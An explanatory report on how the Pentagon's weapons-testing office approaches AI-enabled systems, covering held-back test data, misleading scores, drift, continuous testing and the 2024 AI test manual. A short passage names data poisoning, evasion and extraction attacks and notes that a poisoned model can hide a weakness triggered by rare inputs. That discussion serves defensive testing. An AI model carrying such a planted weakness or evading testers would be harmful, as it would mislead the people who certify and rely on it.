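# What the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation Has Said About Testing AI Systems

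## The testing office and why it says AI is hard to test

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the United States Department of Defense official who judges whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. The director makes these judgments independently of the people who build and buy the weapons. Congress created the post in 1983, and the director's office, also called DOT&E, reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Since about 2018, its directors have written that artificial intelligence (AI) is hard to test with the usual methods, and in December 2024 the office issued its first manual on testing systems that use AI.

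### What the office tests and decides

In developmental testing, a program's engineers look for faults and check the system against its specifications during design and engineering. In operational testing, the people who will use the system try it under realistic conditions and threats. A radar that meets every line of its specification can still fail operational testing because a tired crew misreads the display or an enemy jams the signal. Live fire testing measures how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is.

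The office uses the results to judge whether a system is effective (it accomplishes its mission), suitable (troops can use it and keep it working in the field) and survivable (it withstands attack, including cyberattack). Robert Behler, then director, wrote in DOT&E's *FY 2020 Annual Report* that the evaluations determine whether a system "does what it's supposed to" and whether troops can use it safely and depend on it in combat. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E judged 11 of 17 programs effective, 9 of 16 suitable and 3 of 12 survivable.

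These powers come from Title 10 of the United States Code. Amy Henninger named sections 139, 4171 and 4172 as the basis of the job in her answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger*. Section 139 bars choosing the director on the basis of political affiliation and requires the office's annual report. The director also approves test plans for every program on an oversight list, which included 266 systems in September 2023.

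DOT&E rarely rejects a test plan outright. According to its *FY 2018 Annual Report* (2018), the office approved 92 operational test plans that year and turned down one, for a trial of an Army intelligence system. In fiscal 2023 it approved 59 and again turned down one. The office has more leverage than these counts show, because it often sets conditions before it approves a plan, such as wider coverage of threats or use of the latest software version. It can also hold up a program by withholding a report. By law, the F-35 fighter could not move past low-rate production without a report from the office. Behler wrote in 2020 that the office could not write it until pilots had completed 64 trials in a simulator that was then more than three years late.

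Behler served for about three years from late 2017. Raymond O'Toole then led the office as acting head until Nickolas Guertin, an engineer from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, took the oath on 20 December 2021. Douglas Schmidt followed in April 2024. Carroll Quade later served as acting head, and Henninger was director by March 2026.

### Why AI strains the usual tests

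AI first appeared in the office's reports in 2018. Behler grouped it with hypersonic weapons, directed energy and quantum systems, and asked for better test facilities, "novel T&E [test and evaluation] methods" and new skills. Behler also pointed out that the Pentagon had been testing and fielding systems with autonomous functions for decades.

A year later, DOT&E's *FY19 Test and Evaluation Resources* explained why autonomous systems are hard to test. These systems, which have authority to make decisions without human intervention, "may learn and evolve over time" and may show emergent behaviour, which nobody designed into them. They would also work in teams with people and with each other. Testing them would require new methods and evaluation frameworks, as well as test beds and ranges. Of $150 million that Congress provided for modernizing test facilities, $10 million went to tools for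 stressing AI algorithms that fuse data, another $10 million to autonomy, robotics and cyberspace together, and $55 million to hypersonics.

Behler's Science and Technology Strategic Plan of January 2021 went further and promised new test concepts where the existing ones were "not defensible". The plan had five focus areas, which DOT&E later listed as software and cybersecurity, next-generation test capabilities, an integrated test life cycle, digital transformation and the workforce. The staff discussed AI under next-generation test capabilities rather than as its own focus area, and included it among several technologies that would challenge existing methods.

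AI-enabled systems, which operate wholly or partly by AI, are hard to test partly because of how they acquire their behavior. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rule, such as sounding an alarm if an aircraft comes closer than a set distance. A tester can read that rule, try values on either side of the threshold and be fairly confident about the rest. In machine learning, developers supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs match them. No line of code states what a tank looks like, so a correct answer on one image is weaker evidence about the next image than a correct alarm is about the next aircraft. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for developmental testers, warns that such "black box" components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios".

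Learning from data also gives an enemy a new way to attack an AI system, by tampering with that data. *Proven Warfighting Capabilities Delivered at the Speed of Need* (Hobson, Werner and colleagues, 2023), a paper by members of Guertin's staff, says that testers must look for weaknesses caused by faulty design and by maliciously inserted data or code. A tester who examines only the finished program can miss weaknesses that were inserted maliciously.

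Results may also differ from one test run to the next. Some AI systems contain deliberate randomness. Others give the same output for the same input, but outdoors the input never repeats exactly, because the light changes or the target turns a few degrees. Testers then have to estimate a failure rate, which takes many runs. If a system fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Thirty clean runs are consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true failure rate as high as 9.5 percent, and it takes about 300 clean runs to lower that limit to 1 percent. The F-35 had 64 simulator trials. This problem predates AI, since missiles and radios also vary from one use to the next.

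The problem is worse for AI because its performance can depend on conditions that are hard to foresee. A trained model tends to do well on inputs that resemble its training data and can fail on others, and its designers may not know which differences matter, though snow or a new paint scheme might. Ten such conditions with four settings each make more than a million combinations. Test designers have long handled such numbers by sampling some of the combinations and assuming that performance changes smoothly between them, but that assumption is much harder to justify for a learned model. A failure rate measured on a summer range may be a poor guide to the rate in winter. In USD(R&E)'s *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the Pentagon's developmental testing office concedes that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components.

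Finally, a system may change after it is tested. Developers retrain models and send out updates, and some systems may keep learning in use. Even an unchanged model can become less reliable when incoming data no longer resemble its training data. Testers use "drift" to mean changes in the incoming data or the model's behaviour after fielding that make earlier test results unreliable. Hobson and colleagues asked of AI testing "where does it end?" and then whether it should end at all. They suggested that some testing during operations "might be our new reality".

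The same paper calls AI-based systems "uncertain by nature" because they rely on ever-changing data. That is true of a system in the field, where the office has to judge it and nobody controls the inputs. It is too strong as a description of the software itself, since a fixed model without built-in randomness always gives the same output for the same input.

### What Guertin added

Guertin told senators in October 2021, in the *Opening Statement before the Senate Armed Services Committee*, that testing the way American forces will fight would require "evolutionary and revolutionary changes". The statement tied those changes to complex, interconnected systems and the virtual environments needed to test them. It mentioned AI only as something Guertin had studied at Carnegie Mellon. Guertin addressed AI more directly in written answers for the same hearing, predicting that "we will be challenged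 to test" and use technologies such as autonomy and AI-enabled equipment, as MeriTalk reporter Lamar Johnson reported. Guertin also wanted software and cyber testing to happen "iteratively and incrementally throughout the life cycle" instead of being concentrated in the initial test, as was customary.

That idea became part of the strategy Guertin signed in June 2022. It had five pillars:

- test the way we fight
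- accelerate the delivery of weapons that work
- improve survivability in contested environments
- pioneer the testing of systems "built to change over time"
- foster an agile and enduring test workforce

In the *Director's Introduction* to DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2022, Guertin wrote that upgrading existing equipment is cheap and effective, especially when it relies mostly on software, but that "seemingly simple changes to a system already in the field" can alter its effectiveness, suitability, survivability or lethality. Testers had talked for years about "shifting left", or testing earlier in a program. Guertin wanted them to "look right" as well, into the years after fielding, and to work out "how and when to test systems that have evolved substantially after fielding". Guertin wrote that this was especially important for systems that incorporate AI, autonomy and machine learning.

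Guertin had in effect treated AI as part of a wider problem, which is that systems change after they are tested. Test results for a conventional combat system also go out of date when it receives new software every six months. This framing is practical because the office could build on work it already needed to do for software. But it leaves out the difficulty of testing learned behaviour, which would make a model hard to test the first time even if it never changed afterwards.

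In April 2023 the office published an implementation plan that set a goal of adequately assessing the "operational and ethical performance" of AI-enabled systems. Its staff also reviewed the literature on testing AI that year. DOT&E (2023) reported that they found many tools for detecting drift, simulating attacks on models and explaining outputs, but that industry and academia had concentrated on collecting training data and producing models. The Pentagon's testers still lacked enough information to evaluate AI-enabled and autonomous systems adequately. A tool that scores a vision model on photographs does not show whether a crew using that model will find the right target under fire.

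In a slide presentation that October, Kristen Alexander, the office's chief learning and AI officer, described the risk that the armed services will field AI-enabled systems before testers can define and carry out adequate tests (Alexander 2023, *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*). Her first research priority was to define what "adequate" means for AI. Others were to set test requirements for systems that might change in real time, and to decide what AI red teams (testers who play the enemy) should do. The office planned to try out its ideas on cases that included a robotic combat vehicle and unmanned underwater vehicles. It had by then drafted the manual that it issued in December 2024.

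### Whether AI needs a new kind of testing

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence, said in 2021 that AI needed an entirely new type of testing. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Air Force, made a more conservative recommendation: new test designs that keep the core principles of systems engineering used for other equipment and add elements suited to AI.

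Two points support the commission's view. A single large test before full production cannot show how a model will perform after developers retrain it six months later, and testing a few conditions reveals less about a machine-learning system than about hand-written software. But commanders still need to know whether a system accomplishes its mission and withstands attack, whether or not it uses AI, and realistic threats and real users matter at least as much in testing AI as in testing a torpedo. The two positions are closer than their wording suggests, and much of the disagreement is over whether a new schedule and new data amount to a new kind of test.

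The introduction to the office's fiscal 2021 report called for a "T&E revolution". Guertin noted in the *Director's Foreword* that staff wrote the introduction before he took office. Yet the same introduction reviewed five themes that Defense Secretary William Perry had set for testing in 1995 and found four of them equally valid: involve operational testers earlier, make more use of models and simulations, combine types of testing where possible, and run tests together with training exercises. It also quoted the office's fiscal 2000 report, which complained that weapon technology was advancing faster than the ability to test it. Because the office has made this complaint for two decades, the complaint alone does not show that AI is different. The better evidence is the specific problems AI poses, above all learned behaviour and drift.

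In substance, the documents fit the Academies' view, keeping the old standards of judgement but changing the evidence that testers must collect. Under Guertin's strategy, testers still judge whether a system is effective, suitable and survivable, and they use digital twins, detailed computer models of a physical system, only as an aid to live tests. Henninger also supported live testing at the July 2025 nomination hearing, while asking for automation wherever possible, according to Defense One's *More automation—that's what the pick to lead Pentagon weapons testing wants* (2025). The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, pressed for a larger change in timing, with continuous testing that extends into training and operations.

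Alexander's priorities included new measures of whether AI is ethical, responsible and accountable, which go beyond whether a weapon works. The 2024 manual extends live fire testing to attacks on AI models and their data, and calls for test data that the developer has never seen.

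## The 2024 rules for testing an AI model with data its developers have not seen

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the office's AI manual, took effect on 9 December 2024. Its most important rule keeps some test data from developers. The manual builds on *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which the office issued the same day to govern operational and live fire testing in general. Programs on the oversight list need the office's approval to depart from the manual.

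### Four kinds of data

Paragraph 3.2 of the manual divides the data for a model into four sets.

| Data | Who holds it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers, with access for testers | Teach the model |
| Validation | Developers, with access for testers | Check progress and adjust the settings that control learning |
| Test | Developers and testers | Score the finished model in the same way on both sides |
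| Independent test | Testers only | Judge how the model will perform in operations |

The manual bars using training data to evaluate a model's operational performance, because a model can memorize the examples it was trained on and still fail on new ones.

Validation data expose simple memorization, but developers also use them to choose between versions of a model, and that choice favours versions that scored well by chance. In an invented example, a developer builds 20 versions, each of which is right 80 percent of the time, and scores them all on the same 200 images. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 3 points. If the versions make their errors independently, the best of the 20 will score about 85 percent on average, and the developer will report that score for a model whose true accuracy is 80 percent. Versions of one model usually share many errors, which shrinks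 the effect, but a developer may also try far more than 20 versions, which increases it.

Developers should use ordinary test data only when training is over, but the manual allows them to retrain a model that scores poorly until it reaches the required figures. After several rounds, they have in effect fitted the model to the test data too.

Ordinary test data may also come from the same population as the training data, such as images from a single desert range. A high score would then be weak evidence of how the model performs elsewhere.

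Independent test data address both problems. They share no items with the other three sets, and developers never receive them. Testers base them on existing scenarios, such as those the Pentagon uses for defence planning, and allow for some faulty inputs. The set has to cover both conditions like those in the training data and new ones, to show how well the model performs when conditions change. The items may be real, synthetic or a mix.

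A program can follow the rule and still run a weak test. Two neighbouring frames of a video are different items, so a program could put one in the training data and the other in the independent data, but a model that has memorized one will probably recognize the other. Hidden data also become less useful each time testers reuse them. If testers report a score for each new version and developers keep whatever raises it, the developers will gradually fit the model to data they have never seen. The manual sets no limit on reuse, but it suggests that the independent set should grow over time, which helps if testers score each new version on the new items.

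### Which test data developers may see

Paragraph 3.8 seems to contradict this scheme. Under it, testers are to "withhold and reserve the test datasets" for independent testing, but under paragraph 3.2, developers and testers share them. The glossary does little to resolve this because it defines test data and independent test data in similar words and separates them mainly by whether the developer and tester share the data.

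The simplest solution is to read "test datasets" in paragraph 3.8 as independent test data. Developers and testers would then share one dataset to compare results, and testers would keep a separate one for the final judgement. Testers could instead hold back all test data until independent testing ended, but developers would lack the shared dataset that paragraph 3.2 gives them.

Paragraph 3.7 requires only that independent testing include data "not used for training". Ordinary test data meet that condition, so a program short of time could cite the paragraph and test a model on data its developers had already studied.

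The manual also calls for a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test data. The program manager sets up the role with the test organizations, but the manual does not define it or specify whom the agent may work for. Program managers want their systems to pass, so the testers should ideally settle the agent's independence at the start.

### What developers must hand over

Testers need to see the developers' data, even though developers must not see theirs. Without the training data, a tester cannot confirm that the independent set has no items in common with it, or pick examples that differ from what the model has already met. The Department of Defense therefore has test organizations work with the program manager on contract terms that give them access to:

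- the training and validation data
- the models, including their design and trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts)
- the training methods, including the settings that control learning
- the developer's computing environment
- documents on safety and on software and hardware assurance

The timing of these terms matters because a company that has sold only a finished product may later refuse to hand over its data or charge heavily for it. The testers only advise on the contract, and the program manager is responsible for getting them access.

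Each program's overall test strategy must also include data cards and model cards. A data card describes where a dataset came from, how people collected and labelled it, and its intended use. A model card describes a trained model's intended uses, its limits, and how it performed under various conditions. If a data card showed that all the images were taken in summer, testers would know to collect some in snow. Much of the information comes from the developer, so the cards are more useful for deciding what to test than as evidence that the model works.

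### How a good score can mislead

The test strategy must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all items that the model classifies correctly. Recall is the share of real targets that it finds, and precision is the share of its reported targets that are real:

recall = targets found / all real targets

precision = targets found / (targets found + false alarms)

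A hypothetical detector looks for enemy vehicles in aerial images and finds 95 percent of the targets in the developer's test. Testers then run it on independent data with 200 targets and 2,500 other objects, such as farm trucks and sheds. It finds 150 of the targets and raises 50 false alarms, so recall and precision are both 75 percent. The margin of error on recall, at 95 percent confidence, is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 6 points. The fall from 95 percent is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

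The detector raised false alarms on 50 of the 2,500 other objects, or 2 percent. Suppose a crew uses it over an area with 10 targets among 10,000 objects, and its error rates stay the same.

| Invented example | Independent test | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 200 | 10 |
| Other objects | 2,500 | 9,990 |
| Targets found | 150 | 7.5 on average |
| False alarms | 50 | about 200 |
| Recall | 75% | 75% |
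| Precision | 75% | about 4% |

Precision collapses although the detector is no worse at telling a target from a shed. If s is the share of objects that are targets, r is recall and f is the false alarm rate, then:

precision = s × r / (s × r + (1 − s) × f)

Real targets made up about 7 percent of cases in the test but make up only 0.1 percent in the field, so false alarms there far outnumber real targets. Accuracy is a misleading measure because it is still about 98 percent in the field, and a detector that never reported anything would reach 99.9 percent.

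To reach 75 percent precision in the field with the same recall, the detector could raise a false alarm on only about one in 4,000 objects. The test was too small to confirm such a low rate. Testers would need to run about 12,000 non-targets without a false alarm.

The manual requires independent test data to be "operationally representative". The example shows that testers have to consider the mix of objects as well as the terrain and weather. Copying the field mix exactly would take 200,000 objects to include 200 targets. Testers can instead use a set with a higher share of targets and then calculate precision for the mix they expect in the field, as long as the other objects resemble those a crew would meet.

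Testers must also define what counts as an adequate test. The manual suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the operating environment. It leaves sample sizes and passing scores to each program.

### Testing the model inside the whole system

Whether 4 percent precision is acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. It would be disastrous in a weapon that fired automatically, but an analyst might be glad to check about 207 alerts instead of 10,000 objects. Suppose the analyst accepts 90 percent of the real targets among the alerts and rejects 95 percent of the false alarms. Together, the analyst and the detector would report about seven real targets and ten false ones, for a precision of 40 percent and a recall of 68 percent. Testers can measure the analyst's acceptance and rejection rates only by having real users work with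 the detector.

The Department of Defense therefore requires tests of the assembled system. Its manual is less strict about tests of a model on its own, which it introduces with the words "may include". Testers must examine how the model works with other components and with its users, and the consequences of its errors. Many systems will contain several models, each with its own training data, and the test strategy must cover their combined results as well as each model separately.

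Developers often train a model on large computers and then compress it to fit a small processor on a drone or vehicle. The compressed version may give different answers, so a score from the developer's computers may not apply to it. Training twice on the same data can also produce two different models. Test plans must therefore state when and how often developers train the model, and whether they train it during the test.

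Testers must also assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it operates outside the conditions its designers expected. They check whether users notice unexpected behaviour and can react in time to prevent harm to the mission. The manual also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governable means, among other things, that people can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in ways they did not intend.

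One of the manual's measures is "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system". Confidence alone is a poor measure, because an analyst who trusted every alert from the invented detector would be wrong 96 percent of the time. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for developmental testers, uses the better term "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches the system's reliability. It recommends testing for calibrated trust during development to avoid costly rework. Operational testers could measure it by comparing how often users accept correct alerts with how often they accept false ones.

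### Attacks on the model and its data

The manual's live fire rules, which cover sensors as well as models and data, require testers to include several kinds of attack. In data poisoning, an enemy corrupts the data that developers use to build or check a model. In evasion, the enemy manipulates the model's input to make it give a wrong answer. Interrogation means questioning a system to draw out information.

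In computer security, extraction usually means copying a model or recovering its training data. The manual's glossary defines it only as using AI to retrieve information from data, which is an ordinary use of AI and gives a tester little idea of what to try.

Independent test data offer limited protection against poisoning. An attacker may plant a weakness that appears only with a rare input, and the model will score normally on data that lack that input. This is another reason for testers to insist on access to the training data.

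DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, said it knew of no reported system for assessing fielded military AI for these weaknesses in operational conditions, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers eye project to assess vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence*. The agency planned a project called SABER to build a team with the tools and skills to do it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked the office for a report on testing whether AI systems can survive attack. It made the request in its own report on the fiscal 2025 defence bill, which the Congressional Research Service dates to 8 July 2024. The office completed its report in March 2025, three months after issuing the manual. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists that report by title among the year's finished work for Congress but does not describe its findings.

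### What the manual excludes

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answers. The Department of Defense calls this the most mature area for testing. The manual explicitly excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The office promised to update the manual when test procedures for these and other advanced types of AI mature.

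The exclusion has a technical basis. Testers need a list of right answers to calculate precision and recall, but there are many acceptable ways to summarize an intelligence report. A large language model's training data may also be so vast, or so closely guarded by a company, that testers cannot tell whether it includes their hidden examples. In reinforcement learning, the system's actions affect what it encounters next, so a fixed set of examples cannot represent a mission, and testers need a simulator or a live exercise.

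The exclusion of generative AI leaves a large gap. The Secretary of War's AI memorandum of January 2026 lists "Agent Network" among its seven main projects. This project is to develop AI agents for battle management, and such agents now usually rely on generative models. The general instruction on operational testing still applies to programs that use generative AI, but their testers have no specific rules on hidden data, measures or attacks.

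The manual is not entirely consistent about its limits. It requires test plans to allow for conditions that could push a system outside its expected performance, and gives "hallucinations" as an example. The glossary defines a hallucination as generated content that makes no sense or does not match its source, which is mainly a problem of generative AI. The office may have been thinking of systems that combine generative and other models, but the manual does not explain how to test for hallucinations.

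### Whether the rules have changed

The manual was still in force, without amendment, in July 2026. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the Pentagon's official list under the department's new name, shows it with its original date and no changes, although the list includes changes to other manuals as late as 10 July. The DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, from the Pentagon's university for acquisition staff, has entries up to April 2026, none of which records a replacement for the general instruction. The Department of War's *DoWI 3600.03* (2026), a new instruction on testing cyber capabilities issued on 15 July, still tells programs to follow the general instruction and two of the manuals that the office issued alongside the AI manual.

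The AI manual will probably still be revised. In the annual report of March 2026, DOT&E promised to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals with its partners, though it did not single out the AI manual. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had also made 13 recommendations, including earlier involvement of testers and more repeated testing. The Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one.

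The office wants the overhaul to reduce duplication by making more use of data from contractors and developmental testers. The 2024 manual already allows this and directs testers to use all relevant data, whoever collected it. Sharing would save time and money on most kinds of evidence. But sharing the independent test data would defeat its purpose, so a revised manual would need to state more clearly than paragraphs 3.7 and 3.8 do now that this data must not be shared.

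## Testing throughout a system's life and in realistic conditions

A test on hidden data evaluates one version of a model at one time, as does a single operational test at the end of development. Since 2020 the office has argued that operational testers should start earlier and keep testing for as long as troops use the system.

### Why the office rejects a single final test

In DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025), acting director Raymond O'Toole wrote that the complexity of software and AI models "cannot be adequately tested in dedicated operational tests alone". Testers run dedicated operational tests only to judge the system, separately from the developers' trials. In 2025, Henninger told the Senate Armed Services Committee that enemy threats also keep changing, so leaders learn too little from testing at one point in time. Henninger wrote that AI-enabled systems will need continuous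 testing in service to catch drift and changes in survivability.

Repeating the whole test after every update would rarely be practical. If an update lowered a system's success rate from 90 to 80 percent, testers would need about 200 trials of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop with the usual 5 percent significance test. Few programs can run that many live missions once, let alone every six months. The office therefore wants to gather operational data during development, retest what an update may have changed, and monitor the system in the field.

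The Navy's MQ-4C Triton, an unmanned surveillance aircraft, shows how new versions of a system can be fielded faster than they are tested. The Navy planned to start the aircraft's initial operational test in January 2023, but DOT&E reported in March 2026 that the test had not started. Faults in the equipment for intercepting signals had ruled out realistic trials. The Navy declared the aircraft ready for initial use in July 2023 anyway, and has since fielded five more configurations. The reported faults concern signals equipment, but frequent retraining of an AI model would pose the same problem for testing.

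### From Behler's 40 percent to the report of March 2026

In DOT&E's report for fiscal 2020, Behler argued for combining test stages. The Pentagon had traditionally finished developmental testing before starting operational testing, so a fault that only real users would notice could surface after engineers had settled the design. Behler wrote that work on the B-21 bomber, two helicopters, two torpedoes and other programs showed that integrated testing could cut the time to field major weapons "by as much as 40 percent". This figure is an upper limit, and Behler gave no calculation for it. An AI program that retrains its model throughout development might save less time, because some early test results would come from versions of the model that had since been replaced.

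Integrated testing means planning a trial so that developers and operational testers can both use the data. For example, engineers checking a drone's camera might let soldiers fly the drone so that the same flight provides data on both the camera and the crew. Behler wanted each program to have an approved plan for early operational testing before it entered full engineering development. A board drawn from the program office and both groups of testers would approve each use of developmental data in early operational reports.

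The December 2024 policy directed operational testers to start planning when a program begins, but it gave operational and developmental testing separate instructions. Henninger told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the two should have a single policy framework. In its March 2026 report, DOT&E called for "more extreme measures" to greatly reduce, or even eliminate, the barriers between contractor, developmental and operational testing. The office also plans to use data from early versions that troops already operate.

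Data from real missions are realistic but often incomplete. The Navy fielded two helicopter-borne systems for finding and destroying sea mines in fiscal 2016 without an initial operational test. It later gave DOT&E data from their use in the fleet, but DOT&E found the data insufficient to judge whether the ships' mine-hunting equipment was effective or suitable. A crew searching for real mines does not know how many it has missed, while testers on a range do because they laid the mines themselves.

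### What the 2024 manual requires after fielding

The Department of Defense manual turns the idea of lifelong testing into several duties, though it leaves the numbers to each program.

| Part | Requirement | Left to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Retest criteria | The program manager defines what will trigger new tests and reports after fielding | Which changes count, and how large they must be |
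| Monitoring plan | The test strategy sets out how to identify changes in design or environment that may require more tests | What to measure, and how often |
| Version records | Test plans track changes to data and models, and relate changes in performance to earlier tests | How long to keep old versions |
| Drift detection | Test organizations enable timely detection of changes in incoming data | The method and the alarm level |
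| Fallbacks | Test organizations support automatic alerts, disengagement, and a return to an earlier version or safer mode | When to use each one |

The manual lists new sensors, new data feeds and changing threats as reasons to measure performance again. A program might also require a retest whenever developers retrain the model or a unit takes it to a new climate. But the program manager writes the criteria for retesting and could set them so high, to keep to the schedule, that they rarely apply. The manual places these criteria in the program's sustainment plan. Testers should also ask for them in the overall test strategy, because the office approves that document for programs on the oversight list.

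Drift is harder to detect than a software fault. In DOT&E's fiscal 2020 report, Behler complained that pilots have gauges for almost everything except the state of their software. He called for round-the-clock automated monitoring of software in general, to warn of defects, malware and hacking. When a model drifts because its surroundings have changed, its code may be intact and free of malware, so a monitor that checks only for faults and intrusions would not detect the drift.

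In the previous section's example, the invented vehicle detector raised about 207 alerts, of which 7 or 8 were real. If the count rose to 400, staff would know that something had changed, because chance alone would usually move it by less than 30. But if the enemy repainted its vehicles and recall fell from 75 to 50 percent, the count would drop only from about 207 to 205. The detector would miss a third of the targets it used to find, and staff would not notice from the number of alerts.

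Staff could catch this kind of drift by checking a sample of the objects the detector ignored, but with so few targets they would have to check thousands. They could instead place their own vehicles in the area, painted in the enemy's new paint, and count how many the detector found. They could also compare incoming images with the test images and retest the detector when the two differ too much. Staff can make that comparison without knowing which objects are targets, but it can flag harmless changes and miss a small one that matters.

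Testers also need to test fallbacks, such as reverting to an earlier model or disengaging the model entirely. An earlier model may not work with a new sensor, and it may lack the training that the update was meant to add. Version records help show which combination of model, data and equipment the testers examined. If the model is disengaged, testers need to see whether the crew can take over its work in time.

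### How to combine evidence from different stages

In the DOT&E report, O'Toole called for test methods that "reflect prior knowledge". Bayesian statistics is a standard way to do this. The analyst starts with a prior, an initial judgment of how plausible each possible success rate is, and revises it as results come in. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible. With this prior, the estimated success rate after s successes in n trials is (s + 1) / (n + 2).

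In an invented example, a system succeeds in 45 of 50 developmental trials and 12 of 20 operational ones. The analyst can count each developmental trial as a fraction w of an operational one:

estimated success rate = (1 + 12 + 45w) / (2 + 20 + 50w)

| Weight of a developmental trial | Calculation | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 / 22 | 59% |
| One-fifth | 22 / 32 | 69% |
| Full | 58 / 72 | 81% |

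The same 70 trials can lead to a pass or a fail, depending on the weight. If the system needs a success rate of 75 percent, it passes when all trials count equally and fails in the other two cases, and the verdict changes at a weight of about 0.47. If it needs 65 percent, a weight of one-fifth would be enough to pass.

Counting all trials fully assumes that the system succeeds equally often in both settings, and these results contradict that. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce so large a shortfall in the operational trials less than once in 100 times. Pooling the trials also makes the estimate look more certain than it is. The pooled estimate is 81 percent, with a 95 percent range of about 71 to 89 percent. The operational trials alone give a range of about 38 to 78 percent, which excludes the pooled estimate.

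Testers can defend the weight they give early trials if they base it on how closely those trials resembled operations and set it before they see the operational results. A trial with soldiers and production equipment might count almost fully, and one with company engineers and a prototype hardly at all. For AI, the weight should also fall if developers have retrained the model since the trial. Behler's board would in effect make some of these choices, and the program office, which wants the system to pass, would be a member. Reporting the result at several weights would let Congress see how much it depends on the weight chosen.

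### Whether early data flatter a system

Early trials often take place in good weather, with engineers nearby and no enemy, and the equipment may differ from what troops will receive. In December 2022, for example, the Navy chose to support its production decision for the MQ-25 Stingray, an unmanned tanker aircraft for carriers, with data from a prototype that Boeing owned and flew. DOT&E judged the data inadequate. The prototype had a different internal structure, fuel system and communications, and Boeing controlled it from its own ground station instead of the Lockheed Martin station planned for the fleet. DOT&E had not observed the trials, and the Navy had not originally intended them for this purpose.

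The Navy received its first MQ-25 test aircraft in May 2025, and the office approved a new test strategy that November. The office still wants the Navy to complete an operational assessment, including flights from a carrier, before the aircraft enters service. The office reports that it has too little data to judge the aircraft. Its entry on the MQ-25 does not assess any AI, but it shows that the office can refuse early data when the test article or conditions are wrong.

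Critics of integration can also argue that it threatens independence, because a company whose own trials supply much of the evidence influences the judgement of its product. Henninger accepted part of this argument in the answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, writing that commercial testing is "not independent of development" and that contractors often don't know about classified threats. Henninger said the government should do at least some testing of its own before accepting their results. Behler had likewise insisted in the DOT&E report that dedicated operational tests would remain necessary and that the office would stay the sole independent source of operational findings.

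These replies do more to protect the final test than to protect the testers' impartiality. An operational tester who has spent years advising a program may find it harder to report that the program failed. Using different staff to advise and to judge would reduce that risk but require more people.

### Simulation against live testing

Simulations, like early trials, can make a system look better than it is. Testers still need simulations because some conditions are too rare, dangerous or secret to stage on a test range. The Department of Defense manual tells testers to link live systems with simulated ones so they can explore failures safely, and to check how faithfully the simulation represents the system and its surroundings. Henninger told the Senate Armed Services Committee that, as a rule of thumb, testers should simulate "what we know" and use live tests for "what we do not know", except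 where safety or security requires simulation.

This rule is hard to apply to AI, because testers may not know which conditions will make a learned model fail. Henninger also argued that testers need a virtual range, because testing an autonomous system's responses to many circumstances in live events alone would cost too much and take too long. Testers can use simulation to search for failures and live trials to check what they find. They should also repeat some of the simulated successes live, because a vision model may do well on computer-generated images that lack the dust and glare of real ones.

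An Army air defence system, the Indirect Fire Protection Capability Increment 2, shows why the office insists on checking simulations. Soldiers tested the prototype, which fires missiles from a ground launcher, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico from July to November 2024. Simulated engagements were supposed to supply much of the data. But the Army had not formally approved, or "accredited", the missile simulation for this use, and it failed to reproduce a missile's flight in most engagements.

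DOT&E set those results aside and based its judgement of effectiveness on two live missile flights. The soldiers defeated some of the threats the system is meant to stop, but the Army had cancelled a flight against multiple targets. The office concluded that the system needed more live testing against its full range of threats. The entry does not assess AI, but its lesson applies to AI too, since running many simulated trials does not help if the simulation is wrong.

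A valid simulation can also go out of date. Behler warned in DOT&E's fiscal 2020 report that plans for later versions of the F-35 did not appear to include enough open-air flights to keep its simulator valid as new software arrived every six months. DOT&E says it rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy in fiscal 2025 because the programs lacked the resources to validate their simulations.

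### Henninger on automation and AI

Henninger told the Senate Armed Services Committee that continuous testing "doesn't mean less testing; it means more," and that the key was to do it without more people. Henninger considered the current approach to software testing unsustainable because it could grow only by adding staff, and wanted automated tests and diagnostic tools built into the software. The Department of Defense manual already calls for as much automation as possible, including in regression tests, which check whether an update has broken something that used to work. Automation is well suited to regression tests but less useful for finding out whether a tired crew will trust a correct alert.

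On AI, Henninger told the Senate Armed Services Committee that testers should:

- evaluate the process that supplies training data as if it were part of the weapon
- measure how quickly developers can retrain a model on data from the field
- monitor changes in the system's behaviour and in users' trust
- attack the system actively, using known enemy methods where possible

The second measure is new since the 2024 manual, which covers how often developers train a model but includes no test of how quickly they can retrain it. Fast retraining would let developers correct a dangerous fault within days, but this would help little if testers then needed six weeks to check the new version. A useful measure would therefore cover the whole time from discovering a fault to fielding a tested correction.

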